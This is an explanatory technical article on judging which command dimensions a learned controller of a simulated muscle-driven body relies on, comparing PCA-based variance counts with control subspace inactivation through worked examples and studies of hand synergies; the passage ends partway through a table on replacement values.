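# How to tell which action dimensions a learned controller depends on

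## Learned controllers, their commands and principal components

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a neural network trained to turn each observation of a body or robot into commands for the actuators that move it. A controller for a simulated human body may send nearly three hundred commands at once, thirty times a second. Analysts usually study these commands with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the combinations of commands, called principal components, that account for most of the variation. A few components often account for nearly all of it, but Alexander Mathis's group at the Swiss university EPFL has found that controllers generally need more than those few. Direct tests of how many components a controller needs are recent, and most come from this group and use simulated muscle-driven bodies.

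### The closed loop

A controller and its body form a closed loop, because the command at one moment changes the observation at the next. In *KINESIS*, Simos, Chiappa and Mathis (2025) trained a controller to walk, turn and run on simulated legs with 80 muscles. At each step, the physics simulator gives the controller an observation of 309 numbers: the height, tilt and velocity of the pelvis, the positions and velocities of the joints, the contact forces at the feet, and the pose the body should reach next. The controller's network maps these to a command vector of 80 numbers, one per muscle, and a simple rescaling turns each number into a muscle activation between 0 and 1. The simulator then computes the muscle forces, moves the skeleton and produces the next observation. The loop runs 30 times per simulated second, so a five-second trial contains 150 command vectors.

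Controllers for larger bodies use longer vectors. *MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the controller receives 416 numbers and returns 275 in a table-tennis task, and receives 418 and returns 290 in a soccer task.

Each command vector is a point in a space with one axis per actuator. An action dimension is a direction in that space. It may correspond to a single muscle or to a weighted combination of several, such as more calf activation with less shin activation. An action subspace is the set of all commands one can build from a chosen group of action dimensions.

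Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a numerical reward rₜ at each step t, and training adjusts its weights to increase the discounted sum of rewards, R = Σ γᵗrₜ. The discount factor γ (0.99 in *KINESIS*) makes later rewards count slightly less. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy the commands of an expert controller that already solves the task. Simos and colleagues use "imitation" in a different sense. They call their method motion imitation because the reward grows as the simulated body comes closer to recorded human motion, but those recordings contain no muscle commands to copy.

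Training one controller to copy another shows how much the feedback loop between commands and body matters. In *Arnold*, An, Chiappa and colleagues (2025) trained a single network on 14 tasks, each taught by a specialist controller. They measured performance as the fraction of time steps in which the body met the task's target, relative to the specialist. On a task of walking to a chosen point, the network reached about 7% of specialist performance when it learned only from states the specialists had visited. It reached 91% when it acted during training and the specialist supplied the right command for each state it encountered. Small errors in a command carry the body into states absent from the specialist's own runs, where the network's next command is even worse, so an error that looks negligible in the command signal can end in a fall.

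### More muscles than joints

Unlike an electric motor, a muscle can't turn a joint both ways. It can only pull, so a joint needs at least one pair of muscles that pull in opposite directions (Takagi, Kambara and Koike, 2020, *Independent control of cocontraction and reciprocal activity during goal-directed reaching*). Simulated bodies follow the anatomy, and most have far more muscles than degrees of freedom (independent ways for their joints to move). The elbow figures below come from An and colleagues, and the rest come from Wang and colleagues.

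| Simulated body | Degrees of freedom | Muscles |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow | 1 | 6 |
| Hand | 23 | 39 |
| Arm with hand | 27 | 63 |
| Legs | 28 | 80 |
| Arm with trunk (table tennis) | 45 | 273 |
| Legs with trunk (soccer) | 46 | 290 |

The hand can work with fewer than two muscles per degree of freedom because one muscle can cross several joints. By contrast, *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a full-body model with 700 muscle-tendon actuators for 206 joints.

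Engineers call such a body over-actuated. Since opposing muscles act on the same joints, infinitely many sequences of activation produce the same motion, and a reward for the motion alone does not favor any of them. Simos and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for muscle activation from the reward, which discourages opposing muscles from contracting together. Biomechanics researchers have long used the same approach for the reverse problem of working out activations from a recorded movement. They pick the solution with the least effort, for instance the smallest sum of squared activations. This gives a unique answer, though *Lambda-Hold Control* (2026) cautions that the result often correlates only weakly with the electrical activity measured in real muscles. This redundancy complicates the analysis of a controller, because its commands can vary a good deal without affecting the movement,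 and how much they vary depends partly on the chosen penalty.

Over-actuation also makes learning hard. A controller in training usually explores by adding independent random noise to each command. According to *MSK-Bench* (2026), this noise typically makes opposing muscles contract against each other and stiffens the joints. Wang and colleagues tried two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on the soccer task, with and without a scheme that groups muscles. After 10 million steps, none of the four variants had learned to stand upright.

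How the nervous system coordinates the body's many muscles and joints is known as the Bernstein problem, after the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein. One influential answer is the muscle synergy, a group of muscles whose activity varies together in fixed proportions. If the nervous system controlled muscles by setting the strengths of a few synergies, it would have only a few numbers to choose at any moment. *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026) approximates the activity of 40 right-leg muscles with ten synergies, each consisting of 40 fixed weights and one strength that changes over time. *SAR* (2023) cites evidence that as few as four leg synergies appear to control human walking, regardless of speed or slope. Researchers similarly call groups of joints that bend together kinematic synergies.

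### Principal component analysis

Researchers commonly use PCA to find such combinations in recorded data. It replaces the original variables with new, uncorrelated ones, each of which captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain in *Principal component analysis* that finding these new variables means solving an eigenvalue problem.

1. Let the controller perform its task and record the command vector at every step. With T steps and M actuators this gives a table of T rows and M columns. A hundred five-second trials of the 80-muscle controller above would fill 15,000 rows.
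2. Subtract from each column its own mean. Call the result X.
3. Form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / T, which has M rows and M columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each actuator's command, and the other entries measure how far two actuators rise and fall together. The diagonal adds up to the total variance.
4. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of C, that is, the directions vᵢ of length one and the numbers λᵢ for which Cvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ. Each eigenvector is a principal component: a list of weights, one per actuator. Its eigenvalue is the variance of the commands along that direction. Order them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
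5. Compute the explained variance of the first k components, (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_M).

The variance dimension of a signal is the number of components needed to reach a stated share of its variance, often 95%. One can also rebuild an approximate command from the mean and the first k components. No other k directions give a smaller average squared error, because maximising the retained variance and minimising the reconstruction error are the same problem. *Application of kernel principal component analysis for optical vector atomic magnetometry* uses this equivalence on optical spectra.

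The result of PCA depends heavily on which signal it is applied to. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) applied it to 50 trained controllers of a 700-muscle body. The first component explained roughly half of the variance in joint angles, while the variance in muscle activity was spread across many components. A movement that looks simple can therefore come from complex commands.

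Published percentages also need some care because they can measure different quantities. Jarque-Bou, Scano and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic synergies of hand grasps*, recorded 17 joint angles from 77 people performing 20 kinds of grasp. Five or six components per person explained about 83% of the variance on average, in the sense of step 5. Their better-known figure, twelve synergies for more than 80% of the variation, is a share of components. They pooled 418 components from all the subjects, sorted them into 23 clusters, and counted the share that fell into twelve of those clusters.

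Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), the main alternative to PCA, approximates the table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One table holds the fixed weights of each synergy, and the other holds its strength over time. Because synergies can then only add activation and never cancel one another, An and colleagues consider NMF closer to the synergy hypothesis and ran it alongside PCA.

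### Two muscles on one joint

A body with one joint and two muscles is the smallest in which the part of the command that varies most can differ from the part that matters most for function. The flexor, which bends the joint, receives the command a₁ = c + d, and the extensor, which straightens it, receives a₂ = c − d. Increasing the shared part c raises both activations, while increasing the difference part d raises the flexor's and lowers the extensor's. Suppose c has mean 0.5 and variance 0.04, d has mean zero and variance 0.001, and the two are uncorrelated.

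Each muscle's command then has variance 0.04 + 0.001 = 0.041, and the two commands have covariance 0.04 − 0.001 = 0.039. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.041 + 0.039 = 0.080, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.041 − 0.039 = 0.002. The first is the shared direction and accounts for 0.080 / 0.082 = 97.6% of the variance, so the signal has a variance dimension of one by the usual 95% threshold.

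Now for the joint. If both muscles have the same strength F and the same lever arm r, the net torque is

τ = rF(a₁ − a₂) = 2rFd.

The part of the commands that both muscles share cancels in the torque. Rebuilding the commands from the first component alone keeps 97.6% of the variance, but both muscles then receive c at every moment, so the torque is always zero. Rebuilding them from the second component alone gives the muscles 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d, which loses nearly all the variance but leaves the torque exactly unchanged.

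The shared part cancels exactly only if the two muscles are equally strong. If the flexor is 10% stronger, the torque is proportional to 0.1c + 2.1d, and the shared part contributes about 8% of the torque's variance, still far below its 97.6% share of the command variance. Real muscle force also changes with the muscle's length and velocity, so the cancellation is never exact in a moving body.

The shared component affects the joint's stiffness, because an active muscle resists being stretched. According to *Key Insights into Hand Biomechanics*, flexor and extensor forces oppose each other at the fingertip, but both muscles add to its stiffness. If each muscle's stiffness grows in proportion to its activation, the joint's stiffness is proportional to a₁ + a₂ = 2c and does not depend on d. Contracting opposing muscles together can raise a joint's apparent stiffness by a factor of 4 to 7, according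 to *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning*. In *Tuning of task-relevant stiffness in multiple directions*, the combined activity of two opposing wrist muscles tracked the stiffness that people produced while holding a force, with a median R² of 0.64.

People can also learn to control both quantities at once. Takagi and colleagues had eight participants move a cursor sideways with the difference between two shoulder muscle forces and upwards with the force the muscles shared. They defined the shared force as the smaller of the two forces (c − |d| in the notation above, with equal strengths). With practice, participants took shorter paths to some of the targets that required shared force, and simulations suggested that the nervous system may control the two quantities independently.

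Whether a controller needs to vary c therefore depends on the task. A constant c of 0.5 may work well for swinging a limb freely. Catching a ball may require stiffness to rise just before contact, so a controller held to constant stiffness could fail even though it can still produce every torque it produced before.

An engineer may want to know which of a learned controller's action dimensions can be removed, limited or left unmonitored without changing what the controller achieves. Algebra is enough to work this out for two muscles and a known torque formula. Nobody can work it out from the equations when there are 80 or 290 muscles, non-linear forces, feet that strike the ground and a loop that feeds every change back into the next observation, so researchers have to alter the commands and measure what happens.

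## What explained variance measures and what it leaves out

An analyst can compute a variance dimension from a recording alone, without altering the controller or knowing its task, so it is a common first description of a controller's commands. But its value depends heavily on how the analyst records, scales and pools the commands, and on the cutoff for counting dimensions.

### Where to stop counting

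Suppose a controller has three actuators, and the covariance matrix of its commands has eigenvalues 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. These add up to 1, so each eigenvalue is its component's share of the variance. The first component explains 90%, the first two explain 98% and all three explain 100%. The variance dimension is therefore one at a threshold of 90%, two at 95% and three at 99%.

The participation ratio is a measure that needs no threshold:

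PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The participation ratio equals 1 when a single component holds all the variance and n when n components share it equally. In the example it is 1 / (0.8100 + 0.0064 + 0.0004), or about 1.22. The ratio avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but because it squares the eigenvalues, components with little variance barely affect it. Deleting the third component lowers it only to 1.18.

Jarque-Bou and colleagues used another stopping rule, keeping every component with an eigenvalue above 1. This rule is common when the analyst has first rescaled each variable to a variance of 1. The total variance then equals the number of variables, so the rule keeps only components that account for more variance than a single variable does. With 17 joint angles, the threshold is 1/17 of the total variance, or about 6%.

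An and colleagues used two rules for counting dimensions in one paper, each chosen to match an earlier human study. For 14 leg muscles during walking, they kept factors with an eigenvalue of at least 0.5 and found four, which held 94.7% of the variance. For the joint angles of a hand rotating two balls, they averaged the number of components needed to explain 85% and 95% of the variance. Both rules are sensible for comparing a controller with people, but the two counts aren't comparable with each other.

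### Scaling the actuators

If the three eigenvalues above belong to three actuators that vary independently, their commands have variances 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Expressing the third command in a unit ten times smaller multiplies its values by 10 and its variance by 100, to 2.00. The third actuator then accounts for 2.00 / 2.98, or 67%, of the total variance and moves from the last component to the first, even though the controller is sending the same commands.

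The usual remedy is to divide each command by its standard deviation before running PCA. In the example, each of the three components then holds a third of the variance, and the count is three at every threshold above. Scaling removes the effect of units, but it gives an actuator that hardly varies the same weight as the one that varies most. Leaving the commands unscaled assumes instead that one unit of command counts equally on every actuator. That isn't true of muscles, because full activation of a large thigh muscle produces far more force than full activation of a small foot muscle.

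Some command vectors mix different kinds of quantity. In the table-tennis task that Wang and colleagues describe, 273 commands go to muscles and two set the horizontal position of the pelvis. The controller outputs all 275 as numbers between −1 and 1, and the simulator then converts the muscle commands to a range of 0 to 1. If that conversion is linear, it halves the spread of the muscle commands, which cuts their variance to a quarter. An analyst who records the vector before the conversion therefore gives the pelvis less weight, relative to the muscles, than one who records it afterwards.

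Explained variance depends on the choice of variables as much as on their scale. *Analysis of Hand and Wrist Postural Synergies in Tolerance Grasping* reports the number of components needed to explain 80% of the variation in the postures of ten people grasping objects. It took three components for 11 finger joint angles, four for 15 angles with the thumb included, and six for 18 angles with the wrist as well.

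### Pooling tasks, people and controllers

Pooling recordings can raise or lower the variance dimension. When an analyst pools two tasks of equal length, the combined covariance matrix is the average of the two tasks' matrices plus a term for the difference between their mean commands. If one task varies only along one direction, the other only along a second, and their means agree, each task alone has a variance dimension of one and the pooled data has two. The variance dimension can fall when the means differ. Suppose both tasks vary equally in three directions, with variance 0.1 in each, but their means lie two units on either side of the midpoint along one of these directions. The difference adds a variance of 4 in that direction, which then holds 4.1 / 4.3, or 95%, of the total, so the variance dimension at a 95% threshold falls from three to one.

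In practice, pooling tasks seems mostly to raise the number of components needed to explain a given share of the variance. An and colleagues analysed their controller's muscle commands on 11 hand tasks, from touching a point with one finger to turning a pen. They needed more components when they analysed all 11 tasks together than when they analysed each task separately. The command subspaces of two tasks also differed far more than those of two controllers on the same task, which would explain the increase.

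Pooling data from different people has a similar effect. In *Quantitative Investigation of Hand Grasp Functionality*, two components explained 79% of the variance in hand posture on average when the researchers analysed each person separately. In their earlier analysis of everyone's data together, two components explained less than 65%.

The range of movements matters as well. Jarque-Bou and colleagues list earlier studies of hand posture and the share of variance that the first three components explained in each:

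| Movements recorded | People | First three components |
|---|---|---|
| Five reach-to-grasp movements with similar objects | 5 | 99.6% |
| Grasping, giving and receiving nine objects | 10 | 93% |
| Grasping 57 imagined objects | 5 | 90% |
| Exploring 50 objects by touch | 8 | 80% |
| 25 grasping movements | 10 | 75% |
| Grasping six objects in varied positions | 10 | 65% |

The narrowest task has the highest share of explained variance. Task variety doesn't explain the whole order, since the studies also recorded different joints. Zaaimi, Dean and Baker (2017), in *Different contributions of primary motor cortex, reticular formation, and spinal cord*, cite two studies that allow a sharper comparison between laboratory and everyday movement. In one, two components explained 85% of the variance in joint angles during grasps and gestures in the laboratory. In the other, people wore a portable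 recorder through their daily lives, and two components explained only 60%. Reaching 95% took ten of a possible 19 components. Zaaimi and colleagues suspect that the laboratory tasks made hand control look simpler than it is.

The same caution applies when an analysis pools several controllers. The 50 walking controllers in *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* were trained under different conditions and learned different ways of using the muscles. If the analysis pooled them, part of the wide spread in muscle activity reflects differences between controllers, and any single controller may need fewer components.

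### Exploration noise

A recording can also contain the random noise a controller uses to explore during training. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, the network outputs a mean for each command, and the command is sampled from a bell curve around that mean. An analyst can record either the means or the samples, and the results may differ greatly.

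If the noise is independent across actuators and has the same variance s² in each, the covariance matrix changes from C to C + s²I, where I is the identity matrix. The components keep their directions, and every eigenvalue grows by s². For example, a body with 80 actuators might have mean commands that vary in only three directions, with the same nonzero eigenvalues as before (0.90, 0.08 and 0.02) and 77 eigenvalues of zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to each of the 80 eigenvalues and raises the total variance from 1 to 1.8. It then takes 71 components to reach 95% of the total variance, compared with two for the mean commands alone. The participation ratio rises less, from 1.22 to about 3.8.

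The amount of noise depends on the stage of training. An and colleagues started with a standard deviation of 1.0, which fell almost to zero as the network learned to imitate its teachers. They then reset it to 0.001 for further reinforcement learning. In the example, noise of 0.001 would leave the count at two, but noise of 1.0 would swamp the signal. Their network also gives each actuator its own noise level, and unequal noise changes the directions of the components as well as their eigenvalues. Recording the means avoids most of the problem, but the random part of each command still moves the body, which changes the next observation and the next mean. Running the controller without noise prevents this.

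### Commands without outcomes

A variance dimension describes only the commands, even when all of these choices are reported. The matrix C = XᵀX / T does not include the reward, the ball's position or whether the body stayed upright.

Explained variance does not depend on the order of the commands. Shuffling the 150 command vectors from a successful five-second walk leaves the matrix unchanged, because the matrix is an average over time steps. The shuffled commands therefore have the same principal components and variance dimension as the originals, but they would almost certainly make the body fall. For a given set of commands, PCA also gives the same result whether they were meant for walking to a target or standing still, and it can be applied just as well to a controller that fails every trial.

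A threshold of 95% limits the average squared error of the rebuilt commands to at most 5% of the variance, but that average counts errors of the same size equally in every direction, regardless of their effect on the movement. For the joint with two opposing muscles described earlier, discarding the second component removes 2.4% of the variance but all of the torque. Simos and colleagues object to variance-based counts because small errors in the muscle commands can make a task fail completely. They recommend counting the components needed to recover full performance.

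PCA can also be run on the results of the commands. For the 50 walking controllers, it needed only a few components to describe the forces between the feet and the ground, far fewer than for the muscle activity. This suggests that much of the muscle activity has little effect on those forces. But separate analyses of muscle activity and forces can't identify which muscle components produced the forces and which made no difference.

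### Are the discarded components noise?

Dropping the low-variance components would be harmless if they were only noise, and researchers who describe hand movements with a few synergies often tacitly assume that they are. Yan, Goodman and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Unexpected complexity of everyday manual behaviors*. They reasoned that if it were true, movement along these components should have no systematic relation to what the hand was doing.

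Eight adults reached for 25 objects, some of which they could grasp in more than one way, making 30 different grasps. Three of the eight knew American Sign Language and also signed its 26 letters and the numbers from 1 to 10. Everyone repeated each grasp or sign five times. Cameras tracked 41 markers on the hand and forearm, from which the researchers calculated 29 joint angles. They analysed grasps only up to 100 milliseconds before contact, so that the object could not have pushed the fingers into place.

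As in earlier work, a few components explained most of the variance. Three to five explained 80%, and eight to eleven explained 95%. The researchers then removed components one at a time, starting with the largest, and measured how well the rest could identify the object or sign. They used linear discriminant analysis, which uses labelled examples to find the combinations of measurements that best separate the classes. They trained it on four repetitions of each grasp or sign and tested it on the fifth, using each repetition as the test once.

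With all components present, the method identified about 95% of the grasps. When the remaining components together held less than 1% of the variance, its accuracy was still well above chance, which was about 3%, for both grasps and signs.

Such small movements can identify an object because classification depends on how large a difference is compared with the variation between repeats of the same grasp. If a finger joint's angle differs by one degree between two grasps and varies by a tenth of a degree when a person repeats the same grasp, it separates the two grasps far better than a joint whose angle differs by 20 degrees and varies by 15. PCA ranks the second joint far above the first because it adds up all variation, including variation between repeats.

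Yan and colleagues also considered whether their result might be misleading because the hand moves within a few curved dimensions, which straight components would split into many. They repeated the analysis with two methods that can follow curves. Neither described the postures more compactly than PCA, and with all three methods accuracy stayed above 50% after they removed the 20 leading dimensions.

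The other possibility was that noise spread in a different direction for each object, which could help a classifier even if people controlled only the large components. To check, the researchers built artificial data with all the signal in ten dimensions and a different pattern of noise for each object. The small components of these data did allow classification above chance, which confirmed that such noise can help a classifier. But accuracy fell much faster than with the real recordings as the researchers removed components. In the artificial data, movement along the small components was also almost uncorrelated between repetitions of the same grasp, whereas in the real recordings it was consistent.

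The experiment makes it very hard to dismiss the low-variance components as noise, at least for the human hand. It included only eight people, three of whom did the signing, and it measured joint angles, not the commands sent to the muscles. Yan and colleagues point out that the hand may be an exception, because its movements have more dimensions than those of other parts of the body.

### Signals in the brain

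In a companion experiment from the same university, Okorokova, Goodman and colleagues looked for these small components in brain activity (*Decoding hand kinematics from population responses in sensorimotor cortex during grasping*, 2020). They trained two monkeys to take 35 objects from a robotic arm. They tracked the animals' hands while electrodes recorded single neurons in the motor cortex, which helps to produce movement, and the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin, muscles and joints.

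Seven or eight components explained 95% of the variance in joint angles, but the objects could still be identified well above chance without the first eight. The researchers then removed components from the largest down and tried to reconstruct the hand's movement along the remaining ones from neural activity. They did better than chance even for the low-variance components. For comparison, they randomly shifted the recorded nerve impulses in time within each trial, and the reconstruction was poor.

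Measurement error in the cameras could not produce this result, because it doesn't affect neurons in the brain. So the small components must be real movements of the hand, and some neural activity varies with them. It's less clear that they are intentional. The somatosensory cortex responds to movements regardless of their cause, and the main reconstruction used neural activity from up to 150 milliseconds after each posture as well as before it. A version restricted to activity before each posture did only slightly worse overall. That is some evidence of intention, but the earlier activity can still carry feedback about a movement already under way. Okorokova and colleagues conclude that the small components are under voluntary control because they depend on the object. This dependence is well established, but it isn't enough to show voluntary control.

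### Mechanical coupling

We still need to rule out the body's mechanics as the source of the pattern. Joints in the hand share tendons and muscles, and *Synergy-Based Sensor Reduction for Recording the Whole Hand Kinematics* attributes their coordination to both mechanical and neurological coupling. Yan and colleagues also note that people can't move one finger without some movement in the others. If the ring finger follows the middle finger, and the middle finger bends differently for a cup than for a key, the ring finger's angle will help identify the object even if nothing controls it separately.

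Zaaimi and colleagues cite a demonstration in which motors pulled the tendons of a cadaver's hand to make the index finger perform a task. The finger's structure alone required certain muscles to act together for the task to succeed. A standard analysis would have shown synergies, although the controller contained none.

Coupling between joints can explain the small components only if the joints do not move in proportion. If tendons move a second joint by exactly a tenth of the first joint's angle q, the two angles are perfectly correlated. PCA merges them into one component, and removing that component removes both movements. If the second joint instead moves by 0.1q², and q takes all values between −1 and 1 equally often, the two angles are uncorrelated. PCA then lists the second joint as a separate component with 0.27% of the variance. This component repeats reliably from trial to trial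 and carries information about the grasp, even though the first joint's angle completely determines it.

The curve-following methods that Yan and colleagues tried should catch simple couplings of this kind, and classification still worked with them. This makes a purely mechanical explanation less likely, though Yan and colleagues accept that there might be a curved set that neither method can capture. *Neural bases of hand synergies* explains that the hand's shape at contact reflects both what the brain planned and how the object pushes back, which is why one early study asked people to grasp imaginary objects. Yan and colleagues avoided the object's influence by stopping before contact.

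Coupling in a simulated body can affect the controller's commands even though no tendons link the outputs of its network. The network computes each command from an observation that includes many joint angles, and the skeleton makes those angles move together. A small, repeatable pattern in the commands may therefore only reflect this coupling.

### Structured and used

A component is structured if movement or command along it varies repeatably with the task, and used if the controller performs worse without it. The hand studies provide strong evidence that the low-variance components are structured, but they did not test whether the controller uses them, because nobody removed those components from a hand's movement and measured its grip.

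A movement can carry information about a task without affecting whether the task succeeds. Someone talking on the telephone may gesture with the free hand, and an observer could perhaps identify some of the words from video of the gestures. The person at the other end would understand just as well if that hand stayed still. Information can also be redundant. Yan and colleagues could identify objects and letters accurately from a few of the largest components, so the small ones may repeat what the large ones already provide. Classification accuracy can't show whether a slightly imprecise hand shape would make someone drop the object.

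Training does not reliably remove structured variation that serves no purpose. A penalty on squared muscle activation discourages it, but only in proportion to its variance. If the mean activation is unchanged, variation with a variance of 0.0001 raises the average squared activation by 0.0001. The penalty therefore has the least effect on the components with the least variance.

A controller can also use a component that doesn't appear structured in a test like this one. Suppose a walking controller makes small corrections when random jolts hit the body. The corrections have no fixed relation to the direction of the walk or the target, so a classifier couldn't predict either from them. Yet the body might fall without them. Classifying task conditions can therefore miss components that a controller needs and pick out some that it doesn't.

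Only an intervention can distinguish the two cases. An and colleagues point out that current techniques can't switch off a chosen synergy in a living animal, but in a simulation, one matrix multiplication between the network and the muscles can do this.

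## What it means to depend on an action dimension, and how inactivation tests it

A controller depends on an action dimension if replacing its commands along that dimension, while keeping everything else the same, makes it perform worse. Testing this requires comparing its performance with and without the replacement, and recordings of normal runs only show its performance without it.

To state this exactly, let u be a direction of length one in the space of commands, so that the number uᵀa is the part of a command a that lies along u. Replacing that part with a chosen value r gives the command

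a′ = a − (uᵀa − r)u,

which has the value r along u and matches a in every direction at right angles to u. If J is the controller's average performance over many runs, its dependence on u is J with the original commands minus J with the altered ones.

"Everything else" here means the network's weights, the body, the task and the starting positions. It doesn't include the commands in other directions, because altering one command changes all of these later on through the feedback loop. An analyst could hold them fixed too by replaying a recorded run with the part along u removed, but then nothing would correct the errors as they built up. A replay shows only how the commands along u affect the body, whereas dependence also includes how the controller compensates for their loss.

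A claim that a controller depends on an action dimension therefore applies to a particular body, task, replacement value and performance measure. For example, "this walker depends on component 12" might mean that its success rate on level ground falls from 98% to 60% when component 12 is held at its average value.

### Four claims about a dimension

Descriptions of a controller easily slide between four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

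| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The dimension varies | A recording of the commands |
| It carries information | A method that predicts the task or situation from the commands along it |
| This controller uses it | A fall in performance when another value replaces those commands |
| Any controller would need it | Failure of every possible controller that has to do without it |

Some of these claims imply others. If every controller would need the dimension to succeed, then a controller that succeeds must be using it. And if replacing the commands along a dimension with their average lowers performance, those commands must have varied, or the replacement would have changed nothing. Neither implication holds in reverse. The hand studies bear only on the first two claims.

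The third and fourth claims differ greatly in a body with many muscles. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* compares walking controllers trained under three objectives. One rewarded only the imitation of recorded motion, another also penalised muscle effort, and the third also required agreement with electrical activity measured in ten human muscle groups. The controllers used their muscles in clearly different ways, yet their joints moved almost alike. This comparison can't show which muscle patterns any one controller uses, because it involved no inactivation. But it is good evidence against assuming that walking requires a pattern found in one controller.

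Testing the fourth claim, that every controller needs the dimension, requires re-optimisation, which means restricting the commands and then training the controller further under that restriction. An and colleagues tested frozen controllers, whose weights did not change, and also trained restricted controllers for another 5 million steps by either reinforcement learning or imitation. One controller that succeeds without the dimension refutes the claim. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the training may not have found a solution that exists.

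### From variance to reliance

The usual argument that a controller with a small variance dimension is simple runs as follows:

1. The commands vary mostly within k dimensions.
2. The dimensions that vary most matter most to performance.
3. So the controller relies on those k dimensions and could do without the rest.

Writers often leave the second premise unstated. *Evaluation of matrix factorisation approaches for muscle synergy extraction* (2018) supports the synergy hypothesis by citing a study in which four synergies were enough to reproduce 95% of the data on cats' hind-leg muscle responses during posture control, and another in which three accounted for 81% of the variability in grasping monkeys. The 95% figure measures how well the four synergies reproduce recorded muscle activity, but it doesn't show whether a cat would stay on its feet with the reproduced activity.

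The evidence for the four walking synergies cited in *SAR* is somewhat stronger, because they recur at different speeds and slopes and so are unlikely to be an accident of one recording. But their recurrence doesn't show that a person could still walk without the remaining muscle activity.

The first premise is a measurement, while the second is an assumption about sensitivity, or how much performance falls for a given disturbance along a dimension. For small changes, the performance loss from removing a component is roughly its variance multiplied by the sensitivity along it. Suppose two components have variances of 0.90 and 0.02. If the controller is equally sensitive along both, the loss from removing the first is 45 times the loss from removing the second. If it is 45 times as sensitive along the second, the losses are equal, and if it is more sensitive than that, the second component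 matters more. Ranking components by variance gives the same order as ranking them by importance as long as sensitivity rises by a smaller factor than variance falls. But a component's share of the variance equals its share of the importance only if sensitivity is the same in every direction.

A reasonable argument supports part of the second premise. Large variation in muscle activity takes effort, so a controller trained with a penalty on effort should keep that variation only if it helps with the task. This gives some reason to think that the large components are useful. But the conclusion also requires the small components to be useless, and the argument gives no reason to think so, because the penalty barely affects them.

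### Control subspace inactivation

Control subspace inactivation (CSI) tests the conclusion by sending only the chosen components to the muscles. *Acquiring musculoskeletal skills with curriculum-based reinforcement learning* (Chiappa, Tano and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to study a network that rotates two Baoding balls in the palm of a simulated hand with 39 muscles. The network had won the first MyoChallenge competition. The basic procedure has five steps.

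1. Run the unaltered controller for many episodes, or complete attempts at the task. Record every command and measure normal performance.
2. Compute the mean command m and the principal components. Put the first k components side by side as the columns of a matrix Uₖ.
3. Start new episodes. At each step, let the controller compute its command a from the current observation, and send the body this command instead:

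   a′ = m + UₖUₖᵀ(a − m).

Uₖᵀ(a − m) gives the strengths of the k components, and multiplying by Uₖ turns those strengths back into commands for all the actuators. The test runs each episode to its end, so that the effects of the altered commands can build up, and averages the performance. It repeats this for every k from 0 to the number of actuators M and plots performance against k.

In the joint with two opposing muscles, for example, the mean command was (0.5, 0.5), and the first component was the activation both muscles share. Suppose the controller computes the command (0.62, 0.58), which deviates from the mean by (0.12, 0.08). Keeping only the first component replaces both deviations with their average, 0.10, so the muscles receive (0.60, 0.60). This removes the difference of 0.04 that would have bent the joint, and any difference between the muscles at other steps is removed in the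 same way.

The two ends of the curve are useful checks. With k = M, the altered command equals the original, so performance must match normal. With k = 0, the body receives m at every step, which shows how much of the task a constant command achieves. The functional dimension is the number of components at which performance reaches a stated share of normal. Performance may fall as k increases, because a component can do harm until another that cancels its effect is added, so it is safer to take the smallest k from which the curve stays above the stated share.

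For each of their 11 hand tasks, An and colleagues ran 100 episodes at each cut-off with task-specific components and another 100 with pooled ones. Testing all 39 cut-offs this way takes 85,800 episodes for PCA alone.

They repeated the analysis with NMF, which needs a different formula because its synergies are generally not at right angles to one another. The analyst has to find the synergies' strengths by solving a small least-squares problem at each step. Allowing negative strengths would permit commands that the synergy hypothesis rules out. The analyst also has to refit the synergies for each k, because the best set of three doesn't generally contain the best set of two.

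With either method, the recording determines which directions count as major. A walker recorded on smooth, successful runs rarely issues the commands that would save it from a stumble, so those commands lie mostly along low-variance components. CSI removes everything outside the subspace, including these recovery commands. If the altered commands then make the walker stumble more often, it will need the recovery commands more often but no longer have them.

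### What replaces the removed part

The formula above keeps the mean command and removes only variation around it. Projecting the whole command with UₖUₖᵀa, without restoring m, can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the flexor of the two-muscle joint has a mean activation of 0.5 and the extensor 0.3, because the flexor has to hold the forearm up against gravity. The first component is still the shared one. If the analyst restores the mean, a controller restricted to that component can keep the forearm up. Without the mean, the projection turns the average command (0.5, 0.3) into (0.4, 0.4), so the muscles cancel each other and the forearm drops. The curve would show that one component is enough to hold the arm still if the mean is restored, but that two are necessary if it isn't.

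An and colleagues describe the projection in their methods but do not state whether they restore the mean. Chiappa and colleagues have released the network weights, recorded runs and CSI performance data from the original study, along with the address of the analysis code, so other researchers can check whether that study restored the mean. This choice could matter a good deal for muscles, because their activations can't be negative and so usually have a mean well above zero.

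The analyst's choice of replacement value affects both the size of the disturbance and what the controller loses. Suppose the commands along one component have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives a variance of 0.0004.

| Replacement value | Mean squared change in the command | What the body loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.3² + 0.0004 = 0.0904 | The average level and the variation |
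| The mean | 0.0004 | The variation |
| The value from a random recorded moment | 2 × 0.0004 = 0.0008 | The match between command and situation |

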